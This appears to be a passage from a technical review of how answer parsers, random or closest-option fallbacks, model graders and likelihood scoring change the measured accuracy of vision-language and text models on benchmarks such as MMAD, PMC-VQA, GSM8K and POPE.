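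A random guess among k options is right about once in k times, so if a share u of a model's answers are non-compliant, guessing adds roughly u/k to its score. Gemma's non-compliance rate on MMMU was 27%, close to Pixtral's on MMAD, but on four-option questions the expected gain is only about 7 points. The table shows a gain of 4.0 points, from a single random draw. Llama's gain on MMMU, also from one draw, was 8.7 points, well above the roughly 5 points expected from its non-compliance rate.

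Random fallbacks can also change the score when nothing else changes. On a hypothetical test with 1,000 four-option questions and 250 unreadable replies, guessing would add 6.25 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Two people scoring the same stored replies could easily get results a point apart unless they use the same random seed.

Closest-option matching can also do worse than chance. On PMC-VQA, where most questions have about four options, Pixtral's non-compliance rate was 61% and the fallback added 9.7 points. That makes c about 16%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The method is therefore too harsh on this medical test, which has longer options, although it is too generous on the yes-or-no test of metal parts.

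MathVision had the highest non-compliance rate for four of the five models, and its fallback added nothing to the scores. Hasan and Lwowski use it as a control to show that rambling replies are harmless until a fallback turns them into answers. But they measured each fallback's effect by comparing it with abstention, and MathVision's fallback is abstention, so its measured effect had to be zero. The result shows that MathVision's code gives no credit for unreadable replies, but not how many of those replies contained correct answers that the parser missed.

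### What a human reader found in the replies

Neither MMAD score is a good measure of what Pixtral and Llama answered. To find out what they answered, Hasan and Lwowski had people read 130 of the replies, half from each model. The software had failed to parse 110 of these and had parsed the other 20. The readers saw the question, the options and the full reply, but not the correct answer or any rule's result. For each reply, they recorded the option the model had committed to, by letter or in words, or noted that it had committed to none or had contradicted itself.

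One of the two readers was a study author, and the other did not know the study's hypothesis. They agreed on 38 of the 40 replies that both labelled. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same instructions agreed with the human label on 127 of the 130 replies.

The models committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 unreadable replies, but MMAD's code marked 72% correct. At least 49% of the replies were therefore marked correct without containing an answer. Abstention led to the opposite error, because the letter parser gave no credit to the 17% of replies that stated the correct answer in words, such as "No."

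These shares give a rough estimate of the scores a careful reader would have assigned. If 17% of the unreadable replies in the full set contain the right answer, abstention understates Pixtral's score by about 5 points and Llama's by about 6. That would put them near 49% and 58%, much closer to the abstention scores than to the 65.6% and 74.1% from the official code. The estimate pools two models and rests on 110 replies, so it could be off by a few points, but abstention is still clearly the less misleading rule on this benchmark.

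Closest-option matching can also mark correct answers wrong. Hasan and Lwowski repeated the exercise on PMC-VQA, this time using the language model's labels for the final count after checking them against human labels. Among 48 of Llama's replies, the official code marked 15 correct answers wrong and credited Llama with 4 correct answers it had not given. The code had used closest-option matching on 11 of those 15. Over all 600 questions, though, the matching slightly raised Llama's score, while a different problem lowered it by much more.

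### Parsers that misread clear answers

PMC-VQA's code runs its similarity matching on every reply, even when the parser has already found a letter, and the match can override that letter. On 153 of 600 questions, Llama gave the correct answer and the parser read it, but the matching step replaced it with a different option. Overriding also corrected some wrong answers, so the net loss was 21.0 points. As a fallback for replies where the parser found no letter, matching added 2.0 points, so Llama's score fell by 19.0 points in total. The same code raised Pixtral's score by 7.5 points because the fallback added more points than overriding removed.

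ScienceQA's parser accepts an answer only in the exact form "The answer is X." Llama usually wrote "The answer is (X)." The parser failed on 507 of Llama's replies, and 460 of those contained the bracketed form. For each of those 460, the code discarded a clearly stated answer and picked an option at random.

Llama's official score was 44.8%, of which 30.3 points came from those random picks. When Hasan and Lwowski let the parser accept both forms, and counted anything still unreadable as wrong, the score from the same replies rose to 74.3%. They do not include this in their headline result, because a prompt that led Llama to omit the brackets would have avoided most of the failures. Still, the case shows how a random fallback can hide a mismatch between a template and a parser. If the parser had abstained instead of guessing, the score would have been 14.5%, which might have prompted someone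 to look at the replies, whereas 44.8% looks like the score of a mediocre model.

How strict a parser should be depends on what the test is for. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), a text-only study of whether models decline to answer when no option is right, compared a strict parser with a tolerant one. The strict parser accepts only the requested form, such as "Answer: A". This suits a test of whether a model follows instructions, but it rejects clear answers written in other forms. The study used the tolerant parser, which still requires a valid label, for its main results.

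Tolerant parsing can also cause scoring errors. InfoChartQA's *compare_multiple.py*, the scoring script of a benchmark about charts, first searches the reply for a letter in brackets. If it finds none, it searches for a capital letter with a space on each side. Suppose a model sees the photograph of a dog from the earlier example, where A is Dog and C is Tiger, and replies "A tiger". The script finds the article "A", treats it as option A and marks the reply correct. Because the parser extracted an answer, this error would not show up in the non-compliance rate.

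*AgentVQA* tries to combine the strengths of both approaches by applying its rules in order. Its parser first checks whether the whole reply is a single valid letter, and only then searches for phrases such as "Answer: A". The researchers occasionally adapted those patterns to the way particular models write their answers. This helps a model with an unusual style, but two models on the same benchmark may then be scored with slightly different parsers.

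### When a reply contains several letters

A parser also needs a rule for replies that mention more than one option. A model might answer the dog question with "(C) is wrong, because (C) has stripes, so (A)." A parser that keeps the first letter returns C, and one that keeps the last returns A. VLMEvalKit's *cmmmu.py*, which scores a Chinese-language counterpart of MMMU, counts how often each option's label occurs and selects the most frequent one, so it would return C.

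For short replies, it hardly matters whether the software takes the first or the last option letter. Of the 8,350 MMAD replies that Hasan and Lwowski stored, only 19 contained two option letters, and all 19 came from Pixtral. That may be why nobody noticed that MMAD's own evaluation scripts are inconsistent. All thirteen share one parser, but eleven use the last letter it finds and two use the first.

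The inconsistency became important when Hasan and Lwowski tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It tended to repeat the list of options in its reasoning, so the first letter in its output was often copied from the question. On identical output, the model scored 78.4% when the last letter was taken as its answer and 68.9% when the first was. The last letter matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies they compared.

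The two rules disagreed on 15.9% of the questions. With only two options, every disagreement turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so a net loss of 9.5 points means that using the first letter made about 12.7% of the answers wrong and accidentally corrected about 3.2%.

The non-compliance rate was zero throughout. The parser always found a letter, so the fallback never ran. A low non-compliance rate is good evidence that the fallback did not invent answers, but it is no evidence that the parser picked the right letter.

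One remedy is to limit where the parser searches. MMMU's original code searches the whole reply, while the code for its successor, MMMU-Pro, searches only the text after the last "Answer:". Hasan and Lwowski point out that neither paper mentions the change. Comparing a model's results on the two benchmarks therefore means comparing parsers as well as questions.

In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried several extraction rules on five text-only reasoning models and found much larger gaps. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% when the rule required a phrase such as "The answer is", 47.2% when it searched for a bracketed letter, 66.8% when it took the last capital letter standing alone, and 68.4% when it allowed many ways of phrasing the answer.

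The 53-point range is wider than a careful tester would see. Jo and colleagues wrote these rules for MMLU, where every question has four options, and several of the rules search only for the letters A to D. MMLU-Pro questions can have more than four options, so those rules will miss some answers. The evaluation software's own rule for MMLU-Pro gave 72.1%.

In one reply from their study, a rule that takes the last standalone capital letter as the answer would pick up a "C" that was part of a unit of measurement in the option's text. Questions that ask which statement is *not* correct also cause errors, because a rule that searches for "correct answer" can pick up a true statement that the model considered and rejected.

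A lenient rule can extract an answer even from unfinished reasoning. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies reached the limit of 4,096 tokens while the model was still reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the last-letter rule found an option in almost all of these, and 42.1% of them counted as correct even though the model had not reached a conclusion.

### Three ways to find a number

Questions without options need a parser too. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a text-only set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with numeric answers. Verma used greedy decoding with a limit of 512 new tokens, stored the replies and scored them with three rules.

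| Rule for finding the answer | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| The number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| A number after a phrase such as "answer is", or after a closing equals sign; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed some answers because the model had kept writing after the marker. The third rule missed 472 answers that the first rule found, even though it includes the first rule as a backup. The patterns it tries before that backup matched intermediate steps of the arithmetic, so it often returned a number before reaching the end of the reply.

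Verma doesn't say which rule is right, but the highest score is probably the closest to the truth. A number taken from the wrong place will seldom match the correct answer by luck, so parser errors on GSM8K almost always lower the score. On a two-option question, a misread reply still has a fair chance of being marked correct, so parser errors can raise or lower the score. The 36-point spread therefore doesn't show how far three parsers would differ on an image benchmark with lettered options.

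Another experiment in the same book shows the effect of cutting replies short. With a limit of 256 new tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55% on GSM8K, and 59.2% of its replies ended at the limit. With a limit of 1,024, it scored 93.18%, and only 0.2% of its replies ended at the limit. A parser can't recover an answer that the model had no room to write, so a tester who sees many failures should check how many replies ended at the limit before changing the parser.

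Even when the software finds a model's correct answer, it can mark it wrong when comparing it with the answer key. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured failures to find the answer separately from failures to match it with the key, for 36 models on text-only tasks. They told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, extracted what followed, and required an exact match on multiple-choice questions. They checked the results against marks from a language model, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time.

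Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 points too low on multiple choice. Extraction failures accounted for 0.5 points of that, and failed comparisons for the other 23.3. Comparisons usually failed because the answer included extra wording. For example, the reply "Final answer: B. Cat" follows the instruction, but the extracted text "B. Cat" does not match "B". Gemma-3 27B, a model of similar size, was off by only 0.1 points under the same rule. A non-compliance rate that counted only failed extractions would have been close to zero for both models.

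### How often do parsers fail on other models?

The large effects in Hasan and Lwowski's audit come from five models, all with between about 7 and 12 billion parameters and all run in a compressed 4-bit form. An 8-bit check did not restore compliance with instructions, which compression might be expected to weaken. The audit includes no proprietary or much larger models. Outside MMAD and ScienceQA, most of the fallback effects were between 1 and 5 points. With the parser held fixed, Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in the ranking of the models.

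Other models often follow the requested answer format almost perfectly. *SSMNBench* (2026), a benchmark about people and objects seen from several viewpoints, requires a single-letter answer and reports how often its parser failed on 17 models. The rate was 0.08% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.00% for the other 16, including GPT-5.2. Small models, including a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, did as well as large ones. With so few failures, the choice of fallback can hardly affect the scores.

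Larger models do not always follow the requested answer format more reliably. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and asked them to begin with the option's letter in square brackets. When a pattern search failed, a language model tried to identify the chosen option. Even after both steps, 7.91% of the replies from Qwen2.5-VL-72B yielded no answer, compared with 2.93% for the much smaller LLaVA-OV-8B and at most 0.4% for the rest. Some of these replies were gibberish, and others were refusals or statements that the model needed more context. If the software had picked an option at random for these replies, it would have scored some of the refusals as correct answers.

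The same model can also comply on one benchmark and not on another. In Hasan and Lwowski's audit, Gemma-4-E4B gave a readable letter throughout MMAD, but its answers reached the fallback on 27% of MMMU questions and 61% of MathVision questions. A non-compliance rate therefore applies only to the model, benchmark and prompt used to measure it.

This can spoil an experiment that compares two prompts. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) studied how models perform when they have to answer in a telegraphic style. On the text-only science and mathematics questions of MMLU, Gemma-4-E4B appeared to gain 35.3 points from writing this way. But the parser could read only 49% of its ordinary replies, compared with 88% of the telegraphic ones. That 39-point difference is large enough to account for the whole gain. *CAVEWOMAN* therefore reports an improvement over the ordinary style only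 where the parser could read at least 95% of the ordinary replies.

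## Can a language model do the grading more reliably?

A language model can interpret replies that a pattern search misses, such as "This is a golden retriever" when the question asks for an animal and the options include Dog. Whether this makes scores more accurate depends on the task the tester gives the grader and how often the grader makes mistakes.

### Extracting, verifying and judging

Model graders do three jobs. In extraction, the grader receives the reply and the options and returns the option the tested model chose. Ordinary code then compares that option with the answer key. In verification, the grader receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply correct or incorrect. In quality judging, the grader rates the reply, often without a reference answer.

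An extractor can go wrong by answering the question itself. If a model describes the animal's fur but never names the animal, a capable extractor could work out that the answer is Dog and give the model credit. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which compares how well models understand text in images and ordinary text, forbids its GPT-based extractor from solving the question or filling in a missing answer. The extractor has to work from the reply and the options alone. Refusals, error messages and replies with no identifiable answer count as wrong.

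*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) uses a looser instruction. When template matching fails, four language models each receive the question along with the reply and separately decide which option the reply "mostly supports". The result counts only if at least three agree. This protects against an error by one model, but all four could still attribute an answer to a reply that never gave one.

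A model trained to judge the quality of answers can be poor at checking whether they are correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested JudgeLM, a family of models trained to score answers from 1 to 10, and counted any score above 5 as "correct". On MMLU replies, the largest version, with 33 billion parameters, matched the reference labels only 66.6% of the time. A pattern search matched them 88.1% of the time. Gemma-3 12B, a general-purpose model asked to answer true or false, matched them 98.3% of the time.

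### What VLMEvalKit does when matching fails

VLMEvalKit, by Duan and colleagues, uses a language model to extract the answer from a reply only when ordinary matching fails. If repeated attempts at extraction also fail, the toolkit picks an option at random. Hasan and Lwowski found in the code that when no language model is available, the toolkit records a fixed placeholder for an unreadable reply.

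When a language model is available, the reliability of the grading depends on the model's quality. VLMEvalKit's documentation shows how to run one locally, using a model with 1.8 billion parameters as its example, and warns that evaluation may fail if the local model follows instructions poorly. Some of those failures could then count toward the score as random guesses.

Calling the extractor only after matching fails also limits which errors it can fix. If the matching code mistakes the article "A" for option A, the language model never receives the reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on text-only multiple-choice tasks. A pattern search alone gave the right verdict on 88.8% of replies, and most of its mistakes were on replies where it had found an answer. Adding a trained grader only where the search found no answer raised accuracy to 90.5%, while using the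 grader on every reply raised it to 97.7%.

An August 2025 update to VLMEvalKit sent more replies to the extractor and left fewer to matching. This slightly raised multiple-choice scores, so a model tested before the update is at a small disadvantage against one tested after it.

The choice of extractor seems to matter less. *MMBench* (2023) compared GPT-4, two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model InternLM2-7B as extractors. It left out vision-language models whose replies almost always matched a rule. The largest difference was about 1.4 points, for VisualGLM, and the scores of the leading proprietary models changed by at most 0.3 points. The extractors could still have made the same mistakes as each other.

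### How extraction reduced MathVista's error

MathVista's official code has a closest-option fallback like MMAD's, but a language model tries to extract an answer first. To test how much extraction matters, Hasan and Lwowski also applied the fallback directly to the raw replies. There, the fallback appeared to add 10 points compared with abstention, but it added only 0.9 points after extraction, which they ran on a local model.

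The remaining gain ranged from 0.4 points for Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3-VL-8B to 1.7 for Pixtral-12B. Only 1% to 4% of each model's replies still reached the fallback, so the fallback could not have added more than 4 points to any score.

Hasan and Lwowski take this as evidence that the remedy is competent extraction rather than a different fallback. But the 0.9 points measure only the credit that the fallback still gives. An extractor that assigned an answer to every rambling reply would also keep this figure low, because the fallback would rarely be used, even if some of those answers were wrong.

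Hasan and Lwowski's comparison with human readers is better evidence that a language model can tell an answer from a non-answer. Cohen's kappa for agreement between their model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the human readers was 0.96 on MMAD and 0.84 on 60 replies from PMC-VQA. Almost all the disagreements were about whether a reply contained no answer or several contradictory ones. Neither kind earns credit, and kappa rose to 0.95 when they merged the two categories. But Claude Opus 4.8 is a large commercial model, so this result does not establish how accurate a small local extractor would be.

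### A verifier with 0.6 billion parameters

Lee and colleagues built a verifier into OmniEvaluator, a system that runs several evaluation toolkits through one interface. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, all as text. It writes an explanation and then a rating of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The verifier score is the percentage of replies that get a 1.

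The training replies came from 16 models on 155 benchmarks of text, images, video and audio. Several larger models labelled the replies, to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and incorrect replies. They trained the verifier with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small number of added ones, here about 5 million. The verifier runs on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

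They tested it on 1,566 separate cases whose labels people had checked:

| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.8% |
| OmniEvaluator's verifier | 85.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 56.1% |

The standard error of the verifier's accuracy is about 0.9 points, so its 11-case lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 could be chance. The gap of about 5 points between the verifier and the best commercial graders is too large to be chance. Disputed cases had priority in the test set, so the verifier's error rate on a typical benchmark is probably lower than the 15% measured here.

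The verifier's reliability also depends on the task. On MMLU-Pro, its scores for three models were within 0.3 points of their exact-match scores. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, the normal metric is the share of programs that pass a set of tests. HyperCLOVAX-SEED-4B came first on that metric with 54.2%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B came last with 50.4%. The verifier reversed the order, giving them 76.2 and 86.5. It does not run the programs, so the tests are more reliable here, and the verifier probably accepted many programs that looked right but failed the tests.

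The verifier does not receive the image either. On one question from POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B replied only with the coordinates of a point labelled "bottle". The reference answer was "Yes". Exact matching marked the reply wrong, but the verifier marked it correct. Pointing to a bottle arguably implies that there is one, but a stricter reader would say that the model had not answered.

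### Pattern searches and model graders against human readers

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained an even smaller grader, BERT-as-a-Judge. It is an encoder, a type of model that can classify a text without writing a reply, and it has 210 million parameters. They trained it on about a million labelled replies and compared it with a pattern search for "Final answer:", averaging over 36 models:

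| Text-only task | Pattern search | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics with open answers | 87.3% | 93.9% |

On the mathematics tasks, the search failed to find an answer in more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. On the other two types of task, its failure rate was often close to zero for medium-sized and large models.

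The language model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 supplied both the training labels and the test labels, so BERT-as-a-Judge could have gained accuracy by learning Nemotron's mistakes. Nemotron agreed closely with human readers on 3,212 human labels, which limits how large this gain could be. Larger graders without this training did about as well on multiple choice. On MMLU, Qwen-3 14B reached 98.6% and BERT-as-a-Judge 98.5%. Qwen-3 0.6B rose from 50.2% to 94.3% with training, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a small model needs training before it can grade answers.

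*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, compares both methods with human marks. A human annotator marked 100 replies from each of three models on each of four text-only benchmarks, 1,200 in all. The model grade was the average verdict of Nemotron-49B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy according to the pattern search, the model graders and the human, in that order.

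| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84 / 88.7 / 89 | 79 / 84 / 85 | 80 / 80 / 80 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56 / 66.3 / 66 | 59 / 73.7 / 73 | 59 / 61 / 59 |
| GSM8K | 57 / 92.3 / 92 | 59 / 90 / 90 | 82 / 93 / 93 |
| GPQA | 42 / 49.3 / 50 | 54 / 64 / 62 | 46 / 46.3 / 46 |

On average, the pattern search's scores differed from the human scores by 10.7 points, and the model graders' scores differed by 0.6 points. The correlation with individual human marks was never below 0.96 for the model graders but fell as low as 0.34 for the pattern search. On MMLU, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen when graded by the pattern search, but five points lower when graded by humans.

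These results are strong evidence against this particular pattern search, which looked for "the answer is X" and often failed when a model put its answer in bold or in a box. A parser that accepted more formats would have closed part of the gap. Gemma followed the requested format more closely, and the search matched the human graders' score for it exactly on three of the four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the search was more accurate than the model graders, which scored Gemma two points too high.

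### Cost, privacy and changing graders

Lee and colleagues raise three practical objections to commercial graders: they cost money on every run, expose replies to another company and can change when the provider updates them. They estimate that grading 32 benchmarks once costs about $49 with GPT-5.4-mini and $279 with Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who repeats this 250 times, across many checkpoints and settings, would pay about $12,000 with GPT-5.4-mini or $70,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

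However, cost is a weak objection for a single test on images. Most of the money goes on text benchmarks, where replies are long. The eight image benchmarks in the estimate have 21,433 replies, which cost $3.53 to grade with GPT-5.4-mini and $20.39 with Claude Opus 4.8. Privacy is a stronger objection for a hospital, or for a company testing an unreleased model.

A local grader with fixed weights avoids all three problems, but it could become less accurate as new models answer in new styles. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested this by leaving some model families out of the grader's training data. On multiple choice, the grader's accuracy on the excluded models fell by at most 0.7 points. On passages, it fell by 3 points for one small model.

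A grader may also favour models from its own family. The *EuroLLM-22B* panel included a Qwen3 model and graded Qwen-3-32B. The panel's score for Qwen-3-32B was one point below the human score on MMLU, equal to it on GSM8K, 0.7 points above it on MMLU-Pro and 2 points above it on GPQA. These differences show no clear favouritism, but 100 replies per benchmark are too few to rule out a small bias, and the other two graders would have diluted any bias.

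Publishing a model's raw replies lets other people repeat the grading with a method they trust. VLMEvalKit saves the replies in one file and the graded results in another, with the grader's name in the file name, and its developers publish such records. Regrading requires complete replies, but VLMEvalKit's default spreadsheet format holds at most 32,767 characters per cell, so a long reply can lose its ending, where the final answer usually is. Since September 2025, users have been able to choose a text format without this limit.

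### When grading errors exceed the gap between two models

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *m* the share of its correct replies that the grader marks wrong, and *f* the share of its wrong replies that the grader marks correct. The measured score is

S = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

If *m* and *f* are the same for two models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − m − f). Such errors make the gap smaller but cannot reverse it unless *m* and *f* add up to more than 1. The ranking can change when the grader makes more mistakes on one model than on the other, as in this invented example:

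| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Correct replies marked wrong | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong replies marked correct | 1% | 3% |
| Measured score | 77.0% | 77.9% |

The grader correctly grades 96.6% of A's replies and 98.6% of B's, yet it ranks the weaker model first. A grader's accuracy can differ this much between models in practice. On multiple choice, BERT-as-a-Judge correctly graded 98.6% of the replies from the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM but only 93.4% of those from the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

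If a grader misgrades 2.5% of each model's answers, the measured gap between two models could be wrong by up to 5 points. This happens when every mistake raises one model's score or lowers the other's. The gaps in *EuroLLM-22B* were off by less because many mistakes cancelled out. On GPQA, Qwen-3-32B led Llama-3.3-70B by 12 points when humans graded the answers and by 14.7 points when models did. An error of 2.7 points makes little difference to a lead that large, but it could reverse a lead of one or two points.

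The leading models' scores often differ by less than that. Among the ten models with the highest averages on the OpenVLM Leaderboard in September 2025, the best three scores on a later version of MMBench were 88.3%, 88.1% and 88.0%. In the original *MMBench* comparison, which used older models, changing only the extractor moved leading proprietary models' scores by up to 0.3 points, as much as the gap between first and third place on the later version.

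A tester can correct for grading errors by having people check a sample of each model's replies. The sample gives estimates of *m* and *f*, and rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

a = (S − f) / (1 − m − f)

Precise estimates require many labels. If *m* is about 4%, checking 100 correct replies gives an estimate with a standard error of 2 points, and reducing that error to half a point takes about 1,500 correct replies. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that a check like theirs takes roughly one person-day per benchmark. A sample of 130 replies is enough to detect a fallback that adds 20 points, but not to decide which of two models is one point better.

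## Does it matter whether the answer is written out or read from probabilities?

Parsers and model graders need a written reply. Likelihood scoring does not, because it picks the answer to which the model gives the highest probability. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which describes a text-only mathematics benchmark, lists three advantages of this method: no reply can fail to parse, random sampling cannot change the result, and the order and phrasing of the options should have less influence. But the score can still depend on which tokens the harness is set to compare and where in the output it reads them.

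### From token scores to "yes" or "no"

Before a model writes its first token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a higher logit always means a higher probability. For a question such as "Is there a couch in the image?", the evaluation software can compare the logits of "yes" and "no" and take the word with the higher logit as the model's answer.

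The difficulty is that "yes", "Yes", "YES" and versions with a leading space can all be separate tokens. Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, compared two ways of handling this. Their "bare" method uses only lowercase "yes" and "no". Their "surface" method gives each answer the highest logit among its single-token spellings. In both cases the decision depends on a signed margin:

m = score(yes) − score(no)

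The answer is "yes" if the margin is zero or positive and "no" if it is negative. The margin m also gives a probability of "yes", 1 / (1 + e^−m), which treats "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers. In one example where the correct answer was "yes", Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a margin of −0.234 with only the lowercase tokens and +0.156 with all the spellings, so including the extra spellings corrected its answer.

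Another option is to add up the probabilities of each answer's spellings, as Pasa, Najjar and colleagues (2026) did for "True" and "False" in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*. This can give a different answer from taking the most probable spelling. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.20, "Yes" 0.18, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.02. The most probable spelling is "No", but adding up the spellings gives "yes", by 0.38 to 0.32.

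### Adding the letters A and B

Zeng and colleagues also turned each question into a multiple-choice one. In the "typed" version, the prompt lists "A. yes" and "B. no", and the harness compares the logits of the two letters:

m = logit(A) − logit(B)

The "reversed" version lists "A. no" and "B. yes" and reverses the subtraction, so a positive margin still means "yes". Adding spellings changes only how the harness reads the logits, but adding letters also changes the prompt, so the model has to run again.

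The smallest model, SmolVLM-256M, gave very different results on the couch question depending on the method. The correct answer was "no". The model's bare margin was −6.604, which puts the probability of "yes" at 0.001. With lettered options, the margin was +2.016 and the probability of "yes" was 0.882. The model's written reply was "No."

The main experiment used 500 questions from the adversarial part of POPE, where the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. The table gives accuracy in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets. Zeng and colleagues estimated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the images, keeping each image's questions together.

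| Model | Bare | Surface | Typed | Reversed | Typed minus bare, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8 | 75.0 | 51.6 | 44.6 | −20.2 [−27.6, −13.2] |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 49.8 | −16.4 [−20.8, −11.8] |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 86.0 | +1.8 [−0.4, +4.0] |

The order of the three models stayed the same, but Qwen's lead over TinyLLaVA grew from 2.8 to 21.0 points. A fourth model, SmolVLM-500M, lost 22.2 points in a separate run with different image processing and hardware.

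The reversed prompts help to explain the losses. In an earlier set of runs, SmolVLM-256M chose the same letter after the options swapped places, and so changed its answer, on 401 of 500 questions (80%). Qwen did this on only 7 of 487. SmolVLM-256M's typed score therefore mostly reflects its inability to use letters as labels, and is a poor measure of whether it can find an object such as a couch.

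These models are very small, with 0.26 to 3 billion parameters, and the largest, Qwen, showed no clear net change. When Zeng and colleagues combined four prompt wordings with different sets of answer tokens, Qwen's accuracy stayed between 0.4 points below and 2.0 points above its bare score. One combination raised SmolVLM-256M's accuracy by 13.2 points, and another lowered TinyLLaVA's by 17.2. The experiment can't show how much the scores of larger models would change. It also compares only ways of reading logits, so it doesn't measure how those results differ from written replies.

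### How 79 answers can change while accuracy moves one point

Suppose that a harness scores N questions in two ways. Let b be the number answered correctly both times, g the number that go from wrong to right, and l the number that go from right to wrong. Accuracy is (b + l) / N the first time and (b + g) / N the second. Subtracting one from the other removes b:

net change = (g − l) / N

total change = (g + l) / N

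Zeng and colleagues ran SmolVLM-500M on 104 yes-or-no questions from ChartQA, a benchmark about charts. Going from bare to typed scoring, 40 answers went from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong. The net change is 1/104, or about one point, but the total is 79/104, or 76%. (Their main results table has a gain of two questions instead of one, which makes little difference here.)

The model's accuracy was only a little above 50% both times, so many of the 79 answers that changed were probably guesses. But two unrelated sets of guesses would differ on only about half of the 104 questions. More likely, the model favoured one answer under the first method and the other under the second. In the extreme case, a model that answered "no" to every question under the first method and "yes" to every question under the second would change all 104 answers, but its accuracy would rise by less than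 four points, because 54 of the correct answers are "yes" and 50 are "no".

The earlier POPE runs, whose net changes almost match those in the main experiment, had these counts:

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in points | Questions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 221 | 121 | −20.0 | 342 of 500 |
| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 119 | 38 | −16.2 | 157 of 500 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12 | 21 | +1.8 | 33 of 500 |

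Qwen's small net change is more reassuring than SmolVLM-500M's on ChartQA, because few of its individual answers changed either.

Pasa and colleagues value likelihood scoring partly because it preserves the model's confidence, which a bare "yes" or "no" does not. But that confidence also depends on the method. Zeng and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. With lettered options, the error rose from 0.221 to 0.409 for SmolVLM-256M and fell from 0.065 to 0.050 for Qwen.

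### When a model favours the letter A

Larger models can also favour one letter. Hasan and Lwowski applied likelihood scoring to Llama-3.2-11B on 600 questions from OmniMedVQA, the medical-image benchmark. The letter "A" had the highest probability on 459 of them, although it was the correct answer only 29% of the time. Accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 56.5% under the benchmark's official rule. The official rule's fallback added only 1.8 points for this model, so it explains little of the gap.

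Likelihood scoring is also an unreliable way to recover a model's answer when its written reply contains no clear one. Hasan and Lwowski checked replies in which a reader had found no single answer. Pixtral's option probabilities favoured the correct option in 26 of 52 cases, which is no better than chance, and Llama's did in 24 of 34.

One remedy is to rotate the options, as circular evaluation does, and average each option's scores. Pasa and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a task where the model picks the one true statement about an image from three, and accuracy on 500 questions was 95.0%. When the model instead judged each statement separately as true or false, and the harness picked the one with the largest margin, accuracy was 94.4%. For this model and task, switching from numbered options to true-or-false judgments lowered the score by only three questions.

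### Letters or full answer texts

A harness can compare the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the answer letters, as the EleutherAI harness did in the 2023 MMLU dispute. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, so this method can favour short options, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) points out. The usual correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. If one option is a single token with a probability of 0.10 and another has three tokens with a probability of 0.40 each, the short option has the higher sum (−2.30 against −2.75), but the long one has the higher average (−0.92 against −2.30).

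Some benchmarks use the average log-probability per token to check the parser. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) parsed the written replies of open vision-language models and also ranked the options by perplexity, which is lower when this average is higher.

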